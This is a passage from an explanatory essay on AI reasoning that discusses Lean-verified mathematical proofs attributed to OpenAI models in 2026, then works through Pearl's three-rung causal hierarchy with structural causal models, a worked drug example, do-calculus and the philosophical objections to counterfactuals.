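In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) take the dispute as a sign that researchers have no agreed way to measure reasoning. They argue that reasoning is not in the language model at all, partly because nothing in a model's written chain of thought checks whether each step is valid. In mathematics, however, a separate program can check the steps.

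### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by Lean's rules.

A Lean certificate does not show that the theorem is the one people had in mind. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's review of proofs released by OpenAI, points out that a person still has to compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture. If someone translates the conjecture wrongly, the result may be a correct proof of a different theorem. Lean also lets users leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", so reviewers look for that word. The main files for these ten results did not contain it.

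On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method's, so probably no fast method can do it. The proof has a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and was so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. A day after the release, it seemed that no human understood the proof yet.

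Twelve days later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time, so they focus much less at a typical moment than at the worst one. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the proof depends on a newly constructed equation, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, but the new proof covers every dimension.

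The models cannot have recalled these proofs whole, because nobody had found them before. They can't have found them by luck either, because a proof with 200 steps and only ten permitted choices at each step is one of 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. The system must have been good at choosing promising steps, which GPT-3 was bad at in Saparov and He's test.

Pattern-matching may well guide those choices. A model could learn which moves tend to work in similar proofs, much as mathematicians develop intuition. The proof would still be valid, because validity depends on the derivation, not on how it was found. If an idea for a proof comes to a mathematician in a dream and every step follows, the theorem is proved. Likewise, a correct proof from a model is a valid inference, even if the model matched patterns to find it and abandoned many bad ideas first.

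It is harder to say how much credit belongs to the language model alone. For one group of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that people helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean versions, but that the mathematical arguments came from AI. OpenAI also reports that the model that disproved a conjecture about distances between points was a general-purpose reasoning model rather than one trained specifically for mathematics, so such results are less likely to depend on special mathematical machinery.

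Published proofs also don't show how often a model fails. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the October release, notes that many of the results have no Lean version and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues". A model can therefore produce an impressive proof and still be unreliable when nobody checks its work.

### Where the premises come from

Even a perfect reasoner can deduce only what follows from its premises. Hundreds of computer science papers had assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to solve certain logic problems, and deduced that many other problems are also hard. In October 2026, OpenAI's system disproved the hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean. The deductions in those papers are still valid, but they are unsound because their premise is false, so they give no reason to believe their conclusions.

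Deduction could expose that false premise because the hypothesis was a mathematical claim, but it can't expose a false premise about the world. For example, OpenAI's models also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which scientists use to describe how fluids move, sometimes predict that a fluid's speed becomes infinite. As Scientific American notes, this is impossible in nature, so the equations can't describe real fluids exactly. The proof alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because the fact that a real fluid can't reach infinite speed comes from physics.

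Similarly, the hotel guest could have Lean check every step from the card to the storm and still not know whether the card is true. To find out, the guest would have to watch the weather for a while, or push the needle and see what happens.

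## Pearl's three rungs defined and computed

When the child pushes the barometer's needle, air pressure no longer determines where the needle points, but it still determines whether a storm comes. Pearl describes this kind of change precisely with a *structural causal model* (SCM), a set of equations that determine each variable's value from its causes and outside factors, together with probabilities for the outside factors.

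Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the full definition. An SCM has four parts, written ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is a set of outside factors, which the model does not explain.
- V is the set of variables that the model does explain.
- F is a set of functions, one for each variable in V. Each function works out its variable's value from some of the factors in U and some of the other variables in V, which are its *parents*.
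- P(U) gives the probability of every combination of outside factors.

They consider only models without loops, so no variable helps to cause itself. Given the outside factors, we can then work out every variable in turn, so all the uncertainty in the model comes from P(U). The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its parents.

The equations use an arrow instead of an equals sign because they work in only one direction. "Needle ← pressure" means that the pressure sets the needle. With an equals sign, we could swap the two sides, and the equation would no longer show that moving the needle does not change the pressure. Pearl (2018) complains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that only a few decades ago scientists could not write an equation for the fact that mud does not cause rain.

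A game with two dice makes a very small SCM. Someone rolls dice U₁ and U₂ and tells us only their sum, X, and their difference, Y:

X ← U₁ + U₂

Y ← U₁ − U₂

If the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0. But suppose the person decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, which is like the child pushing the needle. The report then gives us no information about the dice, so the probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6.

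### The drug example

Bareinboim and colleagues also invented a medical example in which the answers at the three rungs are very different. A quarter of the patients with some disease have a natural resistance to it. Most of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors usually give a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure.

The model explains three variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no: hypertension (Z), taking the drug (X) and survival (Y). It has four independent outside factors. R is resistance, and A, B and C stand for everything else that affects hypertension, prescribing and survival. Their probabilities of being 1 are 0.25 for R, 0.95 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.7 for C. The equations are:

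Z ← 1 if R = 1 and A = 1, otherwise 0

X ← 1 if Z = B, otherwise 0

Y ← 1 if X = 1 and R = 1, or if X = 0 and R = C, otherwise 0

95 percent of resistant patients have hypertension, and none of the other patients do. Doctors treat 90 percent of the patients with hypertension and 10 percent of those without it. Resistant patients always survive if they take the drug, and 70 percent of them survive without it. The other patients always die if they take the drug, but 30 percent of them survive without it.

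The table applies these equations to 10,000 patients. The last three columns show how many patients in each group survive under the doctors' actual prescribing, how many would survive if everyone took the drug, and how many would survive if nobody did.

| Group | Patients | Survive in fact | Survive if all treated | Survive if none treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, resistant | 2,150 | 2,150 | 2,150 | 1,505 |
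| Treated, not resistant | 750 | 0 | 0 | 225 |
| Untreated, resistant | 350 | 245 | 350 | 245 |
| Untreated, not resistant | 6,750 | 2,025 | 0 | 2,025 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,420 | 2,500 | 4,000 |

### Computing P(y | x) and P(y | do(x))

Rung one, association, covers questions about how likely Y is to have some value among the cases where we observe X = x. To answer one from an SCM, we run the equations for every combination of outside factors and add up the probabilities of the combinations that produce the values in question. Of the 2,900 treated patients, 2,150 survive, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.741. Of the 7,100 untreated patients, 2,270 survive, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) is 0.320. A hospital could get both figures from its records without knowing the equations.

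A question on rung two, intervention, asks how likely Y is to have some value if someone sets X from outside. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)). To compute it, we delete the equation for X, put the constant x in its place, and leave the other equations and the probabilities of the outside factors as they were. If a health official orders the drug for everyone, the second equation becomes:

X ← 1

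Now the resistant quarter of patients survive and the rest die, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.25. If the official bans the drug, the equation becomes X ← 0. Then 70 percent of the resistant patients and 30 percent of the rest survive, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40.

In the records, survival is therefore 42 percentage points higher among patients who took the drug than among those who didn't, but giving it to everyone instead of no one would lower survival by 15 points. The results differ because taking the drug, in the records, is evidence that a patient is resistant. About 74 percent of treated patients are resistant, compared with 5 percent of untreated ones. When the official orders the drug for everyone, taking it is no longer evidence of resistance.

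A randomised trial physically makes the same replacement. A coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the doctors' usual reasons for prescribing it have no influence.

### Abduction, action and prediction

A question on rung three is about what would have happened in a case where we know what did happen. Pearl writes it as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. In the drug example, we can ask how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug.

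Pearl's method has three steps, which Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, set out as follows:

1. *Abduction*: use what happened to work out the outside factors, or at least their probabilities.
2. *Action*: replace the equation for X with the constant x.
3. *Prediction*: run the changed equations with the outside factors from the first step.

The first step matters most here. Before we know anything about a patient, the probability of resistance is 25 percent. When we learn that the patient did not get the drug, it falls to 4.9 percent, because doctors usually treat resistant patients. When we also learn that the patient died, it falls to 2.2 percent, because most untreated resistant patients survive. In the table, only 105 of the 4,830 untreated patients who die are resistant.

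In the second step, we set X ← 1. In the third step, only resistant patients survive under the equation for Y. The answer is 105/4,830, or about 2.2 percent.

Rung two uses only the last two steps, which is why it gives 25 percent for a patient we know nothing about, while rung three gives 2.2 percent for a patient who went untreated and died.

The calculation is easy because we have the equations. Wu and Wang point out that the method needs an SCM of the process that produced the data and a way to infer the outside factors from what we observe. A real hospital would rarely have either.

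### Why the doctors are right to prescribe it

The drug raises survival by 30 percentage points among resistant patients, who are a quarter of the total, and lowers it by 30 points among everyone else. On average, it lowers survival by 15 points.

But the doctors choose whom to treat by blood pressure rather than at random. Blood pressure is a good sign of resistance, so most of the patients they treat are ones the drug helps. Of the 2,900 treated patients, 2,150 survived, and 1,730 would have survived without the drug. The drug saved 645 of them and killed 225, a net gain of 420 lives.

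The doctors were also right to leave most people untreated. Of the 2,270 untreated patients who survived, only about 11 percent would have survived with the drug. Overall survival is 44.2 percent with the doctors' prescribing, but would be 40 percent if nobody got the drug and 25 percent if everybody did. It would rise to about 47 percent if the doctors gave the drug to every patient with hypertension and to nobody else.

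A health official who looked only at the hospital's records might order the drug for everyone, and one who looked only at a randomised trial might ban it. Either decision would cause deaths. Both sources are accurate, but neither shows whether the doctors are choosing the right patients.

### The same questions as potential outcomes

Many statisticians ask these questions using *potential outcomes*, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended to observational studies. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. Because we can never see both for the same patient, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the approach as treating causal inference as a missing-data problem.

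Translating between the two languages is easy. Y(1) is the value that the equation for Y gives after we set X ← 1, so P(y | do(x)) is the probability that Y(x) = y. The 2.2 percent figure is the probability that Y(1) = 1 among patients with X = 0 and Y(0) = 0.

Wu and Wang use potential outcomes to decide which rung a question belongs on. A question is on rung two if its answer depends only on the separate distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), the outcomes with and without treatment, and on rung three if it depends on which outcomes occur together in the same person. They imagine two groups in which 40 percent would survive without treatment and 60 percent with it. In the first group, treatment saves 20 percent and harms nobody, while in the second it saves 50 percent and kills 30 percent. The average effect is the same, but a doctor might reasonably feel very differently about treating the second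 group.

Some questions can be classified on more than one rung. The average effect of a drug on the patients who got it is on rung three in Pearl's notation, because it combines the treatment they received with an outcome under a different treatment. Wu and Wang put it on rung two, because it needs only the separate distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) among those patients. They note that people who classify it differently can still agree on how to measure it.

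### Hypotheticals and counterfactuals

A hypothetical question is about what will happen if we act, whereas a counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already settled. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an offer of $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss. Before the toss, heads and tails give you the same chance of winning. But if you guess heads and lose, you can infer that the coin landed tails, which is the abduction step. Your guess had no effect on the coin, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

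The distinction matters in court. In 2014, more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use one of them, Juanita, to separate four questions:

- Juanita has started taking Lipitor. Is she likely to develop diabetes?
- Juanita has developed diabetes. Did she take Lipitor?
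- Juanita is considering whether to take Lipitor. What should she do?
- Juanita took Lipitor and developed diabetes. Was it because of the Lipitor?

The first two questions are on rung one, although one is about the future and the other about the past. The third is a hypothetical, on rung two. Only the last is a counterfactual, on rung three. It is also the strangest, because we already know that Juanita took the drug and that she has diabetes, but not how the two events are related.

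The court also treated the general and individual questions separately. It ruled that the women had not shown that Lipitor can cause diabetes at the three lower doses, but left the question open for the highest dose. It found that they had not shown that Lipitor caused the diabetes in the two cases chosen for closer attention, and Pfizer won.

The invented drug shows that it can be hard to prove what caused a particular death even when nobody disputes that the drug kills some patients. In civil cases, as Pearl describes the rule, the injury would more likely than not have been avoided "but for" the defendant's action. Of the 750 treated patients who died, the drug killed 225, or 30 percent, who would otherwise have lived. If nobody could tell these patients apart from the others, no family could meet the standard, because the chance that the drug caused any given death would be only 30 percent.

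### Where the hierarchy came from

Economists represented actions by changing equations long before Pearl did. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea to a 1943 paper by Trygve Haavelmo, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called it "wiping out" an equation. Pearl credits a slide in a lecture that Peter Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991 with showing him how causal graphs connect to the equations. The slide illustrated how a causal graph changes when someone manipulates a variable.

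Pearl set out the hierarchy in the first chapter of *Causality* (2000) and later summarised it in a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, after finding that many researchers did not know it. Pearl (2001) distinguished ordinary statistics, which works while conditions stay the same, from predicting the effects of actions and identifying the causes of reported events.

The January 2018 paper used the hierarchy to argue that the machine learning of the time had severe limits. It matched the three rungs with seeing, doing and imagining. A shop can use its sales records to find that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which is on rung one. Predicting what would happen if the shop doubled its prices is on rung two and requires more than the records, because customers might react to the new prices in ways they had not before.

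The paper puts counterfactuals at the top because a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and association. We can ask about the effect of doubling the price, for example, by asking what would happen if the price were twice its current value. If we leave out the action, the question is about association. But a controlled experiment can't tell us how the people who took a drug would have done without it, because we can't rerun the experiment on the same people as they were before they took it.

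Pearl and Mackenzie popularized the hierarchy later in 2018 as the "ladder of causation". Bareinboim and colleagues then named it the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and proved that facts on one rung are almost never enough to answer every question on the rung above.

### Dawid's objection to counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued that rung three goes beyond anything we can test, because nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check a model's assumptions about it, although the conclusions may depend on those assumptions (*Causal inference without counterfactuals*, 2000). Dawid also called it "fatalistic" to suppose that each person has a fixed response to a treatment they never receive. The drug example supposes this, since the factors R and C determine whether even a patient who takes the drug would have lived without it.

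Pearl replied in the same journal issue with *Comment*, which compares counterfactuals to scientific laws. Ohm's law tells us what the voltage across a resistor would have been under a different current, and nobody calls the law untestable just because we can't pass two currents through the resistor at once. As for fatalism, Pearl thinks a fixed response seems odd only if we attribute it to the person's identity. He finds it much more natural if the outside factors include everything that could affect the person's reaction, before or after the treatment.

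Pearl also argued that some counterfactuals can be tested. Suppose my headache went away after I took an aspirin, and I ask whether the aspirin was the reason. If it was, aspirin should be more likely than average to help with my next headache. Researchers could test this by giving many people aspirin repeatedly, provided the people don't change much between headaches.

This is a good answer for headaches, but it doesn't work for the patients who died, because nobody can treat them again. Even for headaches, Dawid could say that the experiment tests a prediction about the next headache, and that we reach a conclusion about the last one only by assuming the two are alike. That assumption is often reasonable, but it comes from our model of headaches, not from observing what would have happened.

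Dawid has since moved closer to Pearl's position. Dawid and Musio still think that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting the effects of an action, but accept that we need them to say whether a past action caused a known result. They add that the answers are partly arbitrary, and that more data about the case can reduce this arbitrariness but usually cannot remove it.

Dawid prefers to predict effects with a method that adds a variable to show whether someone has set X from outside or left it alone. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, agrees that this method can do everything on rung two, but objects that it gives up all of rung three. Pearl also argues that its users need a causal graph in mind to know how the added variable should behave.

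*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) accepts part of Dawid's case but keeps counterfactuals. It concedes that nobody can check them against the real world without assumptions, and that they are often irrelevant to causal questions. It treats them as a separate dimension from interventions instead of a higher level.

### Maudlin's objection to a separate third rung

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who reviewed Pearl and Mackenzie's book in 2019, thinks the ladder has one rung too many. Someone holding a fragile lamp over a stone floor doesn't let go of it to swat a fly, because they know the lamp would fall and break. If they know that and keep hold of the lamp, they must also accept that it would have broken if they had let go. Maudlin concludes that nobody can reason at rung two without also being able to reason at rung three.

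Pearl (2019), in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why*, answers that we can describe interventions with counterfactuals but do not have to. To predict the average effect of an action on a population, we can erase the arrows into the variable we are setting and calculate from the graph that remains. But some counterfactuals, such as the claim that a drug caused Joe's death, cannot be written with the do-operator.

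Maudlin's example works because a dropped lamp always breaks. When the result of an action is certain, the hypothetical and the counterfactual have the same answer. In the drug example the answers differ: 25 percent of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, but only 2.2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have survived with it. Someone who had memorised the results of a perfect randomised trial would know the first figure but could not work out the second.

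Pearl's rungs classify questions by the information needed to answer them, and someone who understands both interventional and counterfactual questions may have enough information to answer only one kind. Maudlin may still be right about people, since anyone who can think about what their actions would do can probably also think about what other actions would have done.

### Gelman's doubts about the do-operator

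The statistician Andrew Gelman has a more basic doubt, about rung two itself. In his review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, Gelman (2019) says he does not think the do-operator makes sense "as a general construct", but leaves the reasons to earlier blog posts. He also thinks potential outcomes can handle questions about the causes of a known result, so people can ask them without adopting Pearl's framework. He accepts, though, that Pearl's approach may be the best one for many people.

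The do-operator may not always be meaningful, because some variables can be set in several ways. Wang and colleagues mention the effect of obesity on heart disease as a standard example of a badly defined treatment. A person could stop being obese through exercise, surgery or a serious illness. These would probably affect the heart differently, so it is unclear what P(heart disease | do(not obese)) refers to.

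A related objection is that the do-operator makes no sense for variables nobody can change. Pearl replied in a 2022 article that do(x) does not imply that anyone can set X. We should be able to say that the moon causes the tides without imagining someone moving the moon.

That seems right about the moon, but it doesn't solve the problem with obesity, where there are too many ways to intervene rather than none. A researcher could deal with this by adding diet, exercise and surgery to the model and asking about each separately. The problem is therefore a reason to choose variables carefully, not to abandon the operator. It hardly arises in the drug example, because giving someone a drug is a fairly definite intervention.

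## What separates the rungs and which assumptions connect them

A health official who relies only on the hospital's records might order a drug that would lower survival, and adding records from a million more patients would not prevent the mistake. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, the *Causal Hierarchy Theorem*, about how far the facts on one rung determine the facts on the rungs above.

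Two SCMs can give the same answers to every question on a lower rung but different answers on a higher one. We then can't tell which model is right from the lower-rung facts alone. A higher rung *collapses* to a lower one when every SCM that matches the true one on the lower rung also matches it on the higher rung. The theorem states that the SCMs in which any rung collapses to a lower one have measure zero, which roughly means that they are vanishingly rare. We therefore almost always need some knowledge from a given rung or a higher one to answer all the questions on that rung. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes in, no causes out" had already expressed this idea.

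### Three drugs that look alike

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a small example in which two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, decide what happens to each patient. In the *useless-drug model*, one coin decides whether the patient gets a drug (X) and the other decides whether the patient recovers (Y):

X ← U₁

Y ← U₂

The *helpful-drug model* uses the same coins differently:

X ← 1 if U₁ = U₂, otherwise 0

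Y ← 1 if U₁ = 1, or if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, otherwise 0

The table shows the four equally likely kinds of patient in the helpful-drug model.

| U₁, U₂ | Gets the drug | Recovers | Would recover if everyone got the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | no | no |
| 0, 1 | no | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |

In both models, half the patients get the drug, and half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover, so the drug and recovery are uncorrelated. But if everyone got the drug, half would recover in the useless-drug model and three-quarters in the helpful-drug model. In that model, the drug would help only patients who never get it, so the records don't show its benefit.

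A randomised trial would tell these two models apart, but it can't separate the useless drug from a *save-or-kill* drug:

X ← U₁

Y ← 1 if X = U₂, otherwise 0

Suppose half of all patients recover only with a drug, and the other half recover only without it. A trial would find a 50 percent recovery rate in both arms, the same as for a useless drug when half of patients recover regardless. Now consider a patient who took the drug and died. If the drug was useless, the patient would have died without it too. If it saves some patients and kills the others, the patient would certainly have lived without it. A court therefore couldn't determine from the records and a perfect trial whether the drug caused the death.

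### Why the gaps exist

Rung two never collapses to rung one. If one variable affects another in the true model, the proof constructs a rival model in which a single hidden factor sets every variable directly, with the same probabilities as in the records. In the earlier example of the drug for resistant patients, everyone could be born with a ticket that fixes their blood pressure, whether they will get the drug and whether they will survive. If the tickets come in the right proportions, the hospital's records will be the same, but the drug will do nothing. Survival will be 44.2 percent whether the official orders the drug or bans it, instead of 25 or 40 percent. If no variable affects another in the true model, the proof adds an effect that doesn't show in the records, as in the helpful-drug model.

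Rung-two information rarely determines the answers to all rung-three questions. With one drug and one later outcome, there are eight types of patient, defined by whether they get the drug, whether they would recover with it, and whether they would recover without it. The shares of the eight types add up to 1, so we need seven numbers to describe the population. Records of who took the drug and who recovered supply three, and a perfect trial adds the recovery rates with and without the drug, which leaves two numbers unknown.

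We can change the missing numbers without changing any data. Suppose some untreated patients would recover with or without the drug, and an equal number would die with or without it. If we swap the two groups' outcomes on the drug, it would kill the first group and save the second, but the records and the trial results would stay the same. The general proof uses a small swap of this kind.

Collapse happens when there is nothing to swap. Bareinboim and colleagues give a case in which a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X:

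X ← U

Y ← X

If experiments show that Y always takes whatever value we give X, any model that matches them must have Y copy X in every individual case, so the answer to every counterfactual question is fixed. Maudlin's fragile lamp, which always breaks when someone drops it, is a similar case. Observational records alone would not be enough to settle these questions even here, since a hidden factor might set both X and Y.

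A drug that cured everyone who took it would also produce a collapse, but the cure rate would have to be exactly 100 percent. If we use the seven numbers as coordinates, each possible population is a point in a seven-dimensional solid, and the populations with a collapse all lie on its surface. The surface contains infinitely many points but has no volume (it has *measure zero*), so a point chosen at random from the solid has probability zero of landing on it. The theorem extends this result to any finite set of variables and any smooth way of choosing at random.

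Real systems aren't chosen at random, however. People design light switches and computer programs to give the same result every time, so rung three may collapse to rung two much more often in daily life than among all possible models. This objection doesn't affect the gap between rungs one and two, which exists in every model.

Facts on a lower rung can also narrow the possible answers on a higher one. We calculated earlier that 2.2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, but we needed the equations for that. Suppose we have only the records and a perfect trial. The trial shows that 2,500 of the 10,000 patients would survive if everyone took the drug. The records show that 2,150 patients took it and survived, so the other 350 must be among the untreated. We don't know how many of those 350 are among the 4,830 untreated patients who died, so the answer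 could be from 0 to 7.2 percent. If the trial also recorded blood pressure, the range would shrink to 1.5 to 3.8 percent.

### Answering rung-two questions with a causal graph

The theorem applies to data without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn that it does not make causal inference impossible, because researchers can often answer a rung-two question by combining rung-one data with a causal graph. Showing that the data and assumptions are enough to compute the answer is called *identification*.

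In the drug example, the graph has arrows from hypertension to the drug and from the drug to survival. Natural resistance, which is unmeasured, has arrows to hypertension and survival but not to the drug, because the doctors prescribe it based on blood pressure alone. Among patients with the same blood pressure, those who get the drug are therefore no more likely to be resistant than those who don't, so each blood-pressure group works like a small randomised trial. The hospital can get all the figures in this table from its records.

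| Group | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.2375 | 1 | 0.7 |
| No hypertension | 0.7625 | 0.0164 | 0.3066 |

The *adjustment formula* averages the survival rates over the groups, weighting each group by its share of all patients. If Z is hypertension, the formula is:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

If everyone takes the drug, survival is 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25. If nobody does, it is 0.7 × 0.2375 + 0.3066 × 0.7625 = 0.40. The equations gave the same answers, but here we used only the records and the graph.

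The misleading figure of 74.1 percent survival among treated patients comes from weighting the same survival rates differently. About 73.7 percent of treated patients have hypertension, so the figure is 1 × 0.737 + 0.0164 × 0.263 = 0.741. The adjustment formula instead uses the proportion of all patients who have hypertension, which is 23.75 percent.

The *back-door criterion* determines which variables we can adjust for. None of them may be an effect of X, and together they must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Here, the only such path runs from the drug back to hypertension, then to resistance and survival. Adjusting for hypertension blocks it.

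The answer depends on the graph being right. If the doctors also noticed signs of resistance that they didn't write down, the graph should have an arrow from resistance to the drug. The formula would then usually give the wrong answer, and nobody could detect the mistake from the records alone.

### Do-calculus

For more complicated graphs, we can use *do-calculus*, a set of three rules that Pearl published in 1995. The first lets us ignore an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, the second lets us replace an action, do(z), with the observation that Z = z, and the third lets us delete an action that has no effect on the outcome. To see whether a rule applies, we erase certain arrows from the graph and check whether the relevant variables are still connected. If we can remove every "do" from a question, we can answer it from the records.

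The adjustment formula takes three steps. We start by splitting the question by blood pressure:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

The drug doesn't change the blood pressure that patients had before they took it, so we can delete the action from the last term, leaving P(z). Among patients with the same blood pressure, those who take the drug have the same chance of survival whether the official ordered it or the doctor prescribed it. We can therefore replace do(x) with x in the remaining term, which gives the formula.

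Do-calculus can also find answers that are much harder to see. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, whose work on computational difficulty comes up below, use the standard example of smoking and cancer. Suppose an unmeasured gene affects both, so we can't adjust for it. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and the gene doesn't affect the tar directly, we can still compute the effect from records. We read the effect of smoking on tar straight from the data, compute the effect of tar on cancer by adjusting for smoking, and combine the two. This is the *front-door* formula, in which X is smoking, Z is tar and Y is cancer:

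P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The price is a strong assumption. If smoke also causes cancer without leaving tar, the formula will miss that part of the harm.

Some causal questions can't be answered from records alone, even when the graph is right. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models in which X affects Y and a hidden factor influences both. The models have the same graph and produce the same records, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Do-calculus is *complete*: if the graph and the data are enough to determine an effect, we can derive it with some sequence of its rules. If no sequence works, we need another assumption or an experiment. When the graph leaves out no common causes, the records are always enough to answer rung-two questions.

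### Finding the graph

In *causal discovery*, researchers try to work out the graph from data. Many methods look for variables that are independent, or become independent once we know the value of another variable. These methods often assume *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that cancel out exactly. The save-or-kill drug violates this assumption because it determines whether each patient lives but saves as many as it kills. Researchers who assumed faithfulness would conclude that the drug has no effect.

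Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that violations of faithfulness have measure zero for any given graph, which is a reason to expect exact cancellation to be rare. This is less reassuring in practice, because with a limited sample we may not be able to tell effects that nearly cancel from effects that cancel exactly.

Faithfulness usually leaves several graphs possible. Suppose a yes-or-no rumour passes from Ann to Bob to Cat, and Bob and Cat each get it wrong 10 percent of the time. If the rumour instead starts with Cat and passes through Bob to Ann, the records of what all three believe look exactly the same. In both cases, once we know what Bob believes, Ann's belief provides no further information about Cat's. But if we persuade Ann that the answer is yes, Cat will believe it 82 percent of the time when the rumour starts with Ann, and 50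 percent when it starts with Cat.

Stronger assumptions can let researchers learn a causal model from observation alone. Ibeling and Icard mention a known result that this is possible when the model has no hidden common causes, every effect is linear, and the random influences don't follow a bell curve. Each of these methods requires researchers to exclude rival models before looking at the data, so its conclusions depend on whether they have good reason to exclude them.

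### Assumptions that no experiment can confirm

Ibeling and Icard also proved a version of the theorem that explains why the step from rung two to rung three is hard to justify. They used topology, which describes how close models are to one another without assigning probabilities to them. They showed that the cases in which rung three collapses to rung two form a *meagre* set, one so thin that every model in it has models outside it that are as close as we like.

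This matters because of a known link between neighbourhoods and statistical tests. If a drug has cured all of a million patients, its true cure rate could still be 99.99999 percent, so we can disprove the claim that it cures everyone but never verify it. Ibeling and Icard proved that we likewise can't verify any assumption strong enough to let us work out all counterfactuals from experiments, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment. Knowing the order in which the variables occur doesn't help.

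The result supports part of Dawid's objection to counterfactuals, since it shows that the general step to rung three depends on assumptions we can't verify. Those assumptions may still be true and reasonable. For example, biology or physics may give us good reason to believe that a mechanism works the same way every time.

Researchers can also answer some rung-three questions directly by experiment. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, discuss counterfactual randomisation. For example, an experimenter could note what each doctor intends to prescribe and then toss a coin to decide what the patient gets. The results would show how patients who would normally go untreated do on the drug. But no randomised experiment can measure how many patients would live with the drug and die without it, because that would require observing both outcomes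 in the same patient.

### Why a bigger neural network doesn't help

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proved that a neural network can't reliably learn the true SCM from records alone, however large the network or the number of records, even though neural networks can approximate practically any function. The paper studied *neural causal models*, which are SCMs whose equations are neural networks with random numbers as some of their inputs. For any SCM, some neural causal model gives exactly the same answers on all three rungs. But training on records makes the model match only rung one, and the Causal Hierarchy Theorem still applies. Two networks could both fit the hospital's records perfectly, yet one could predict 25 percent survival if everyone takes the drug and the other 44.2 percent.

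The limit comes from the data, so more units or more training won't remove it. Xia and colleagues get around this limit by building a causal graph into the network. Their method checks whether the graph and the data together determine the effect, and estimates it if they do. Drawing the graph is often the hard part. Xia and Bareinboim (2024) point out in *Neural Causal Abstractions* that a full graph is difficult to specify for data with very many variables, such as the pixels of an image, and propose grouping the variables into fewer, more meaningful ones.

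A network that makes no mistakes on rung-one tests can still fail on rung two. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which ink colour always went with the size of the digit. The networks made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with the labels based on the digits' shapes 26 percent of the time, as often as a rule based only on colour would.

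More pictures of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because shape and colour would have led to the same answer in all of them. Khanzadeh and colleagues proved that when several models fit the observations but disagree about interventions, no learner that relies on observations alone can avoid errors in the worst case, however much data it has. They could find out what a network was responding to by making an average of 13.6 edits to each picture. This works only if the true explanation is among the candidates they consider.

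These results are about systems that learn from records of the variables themselves. Whether they apply to a language model depends on what kind of data text provides.

### Higher rungs are not always harder to compute

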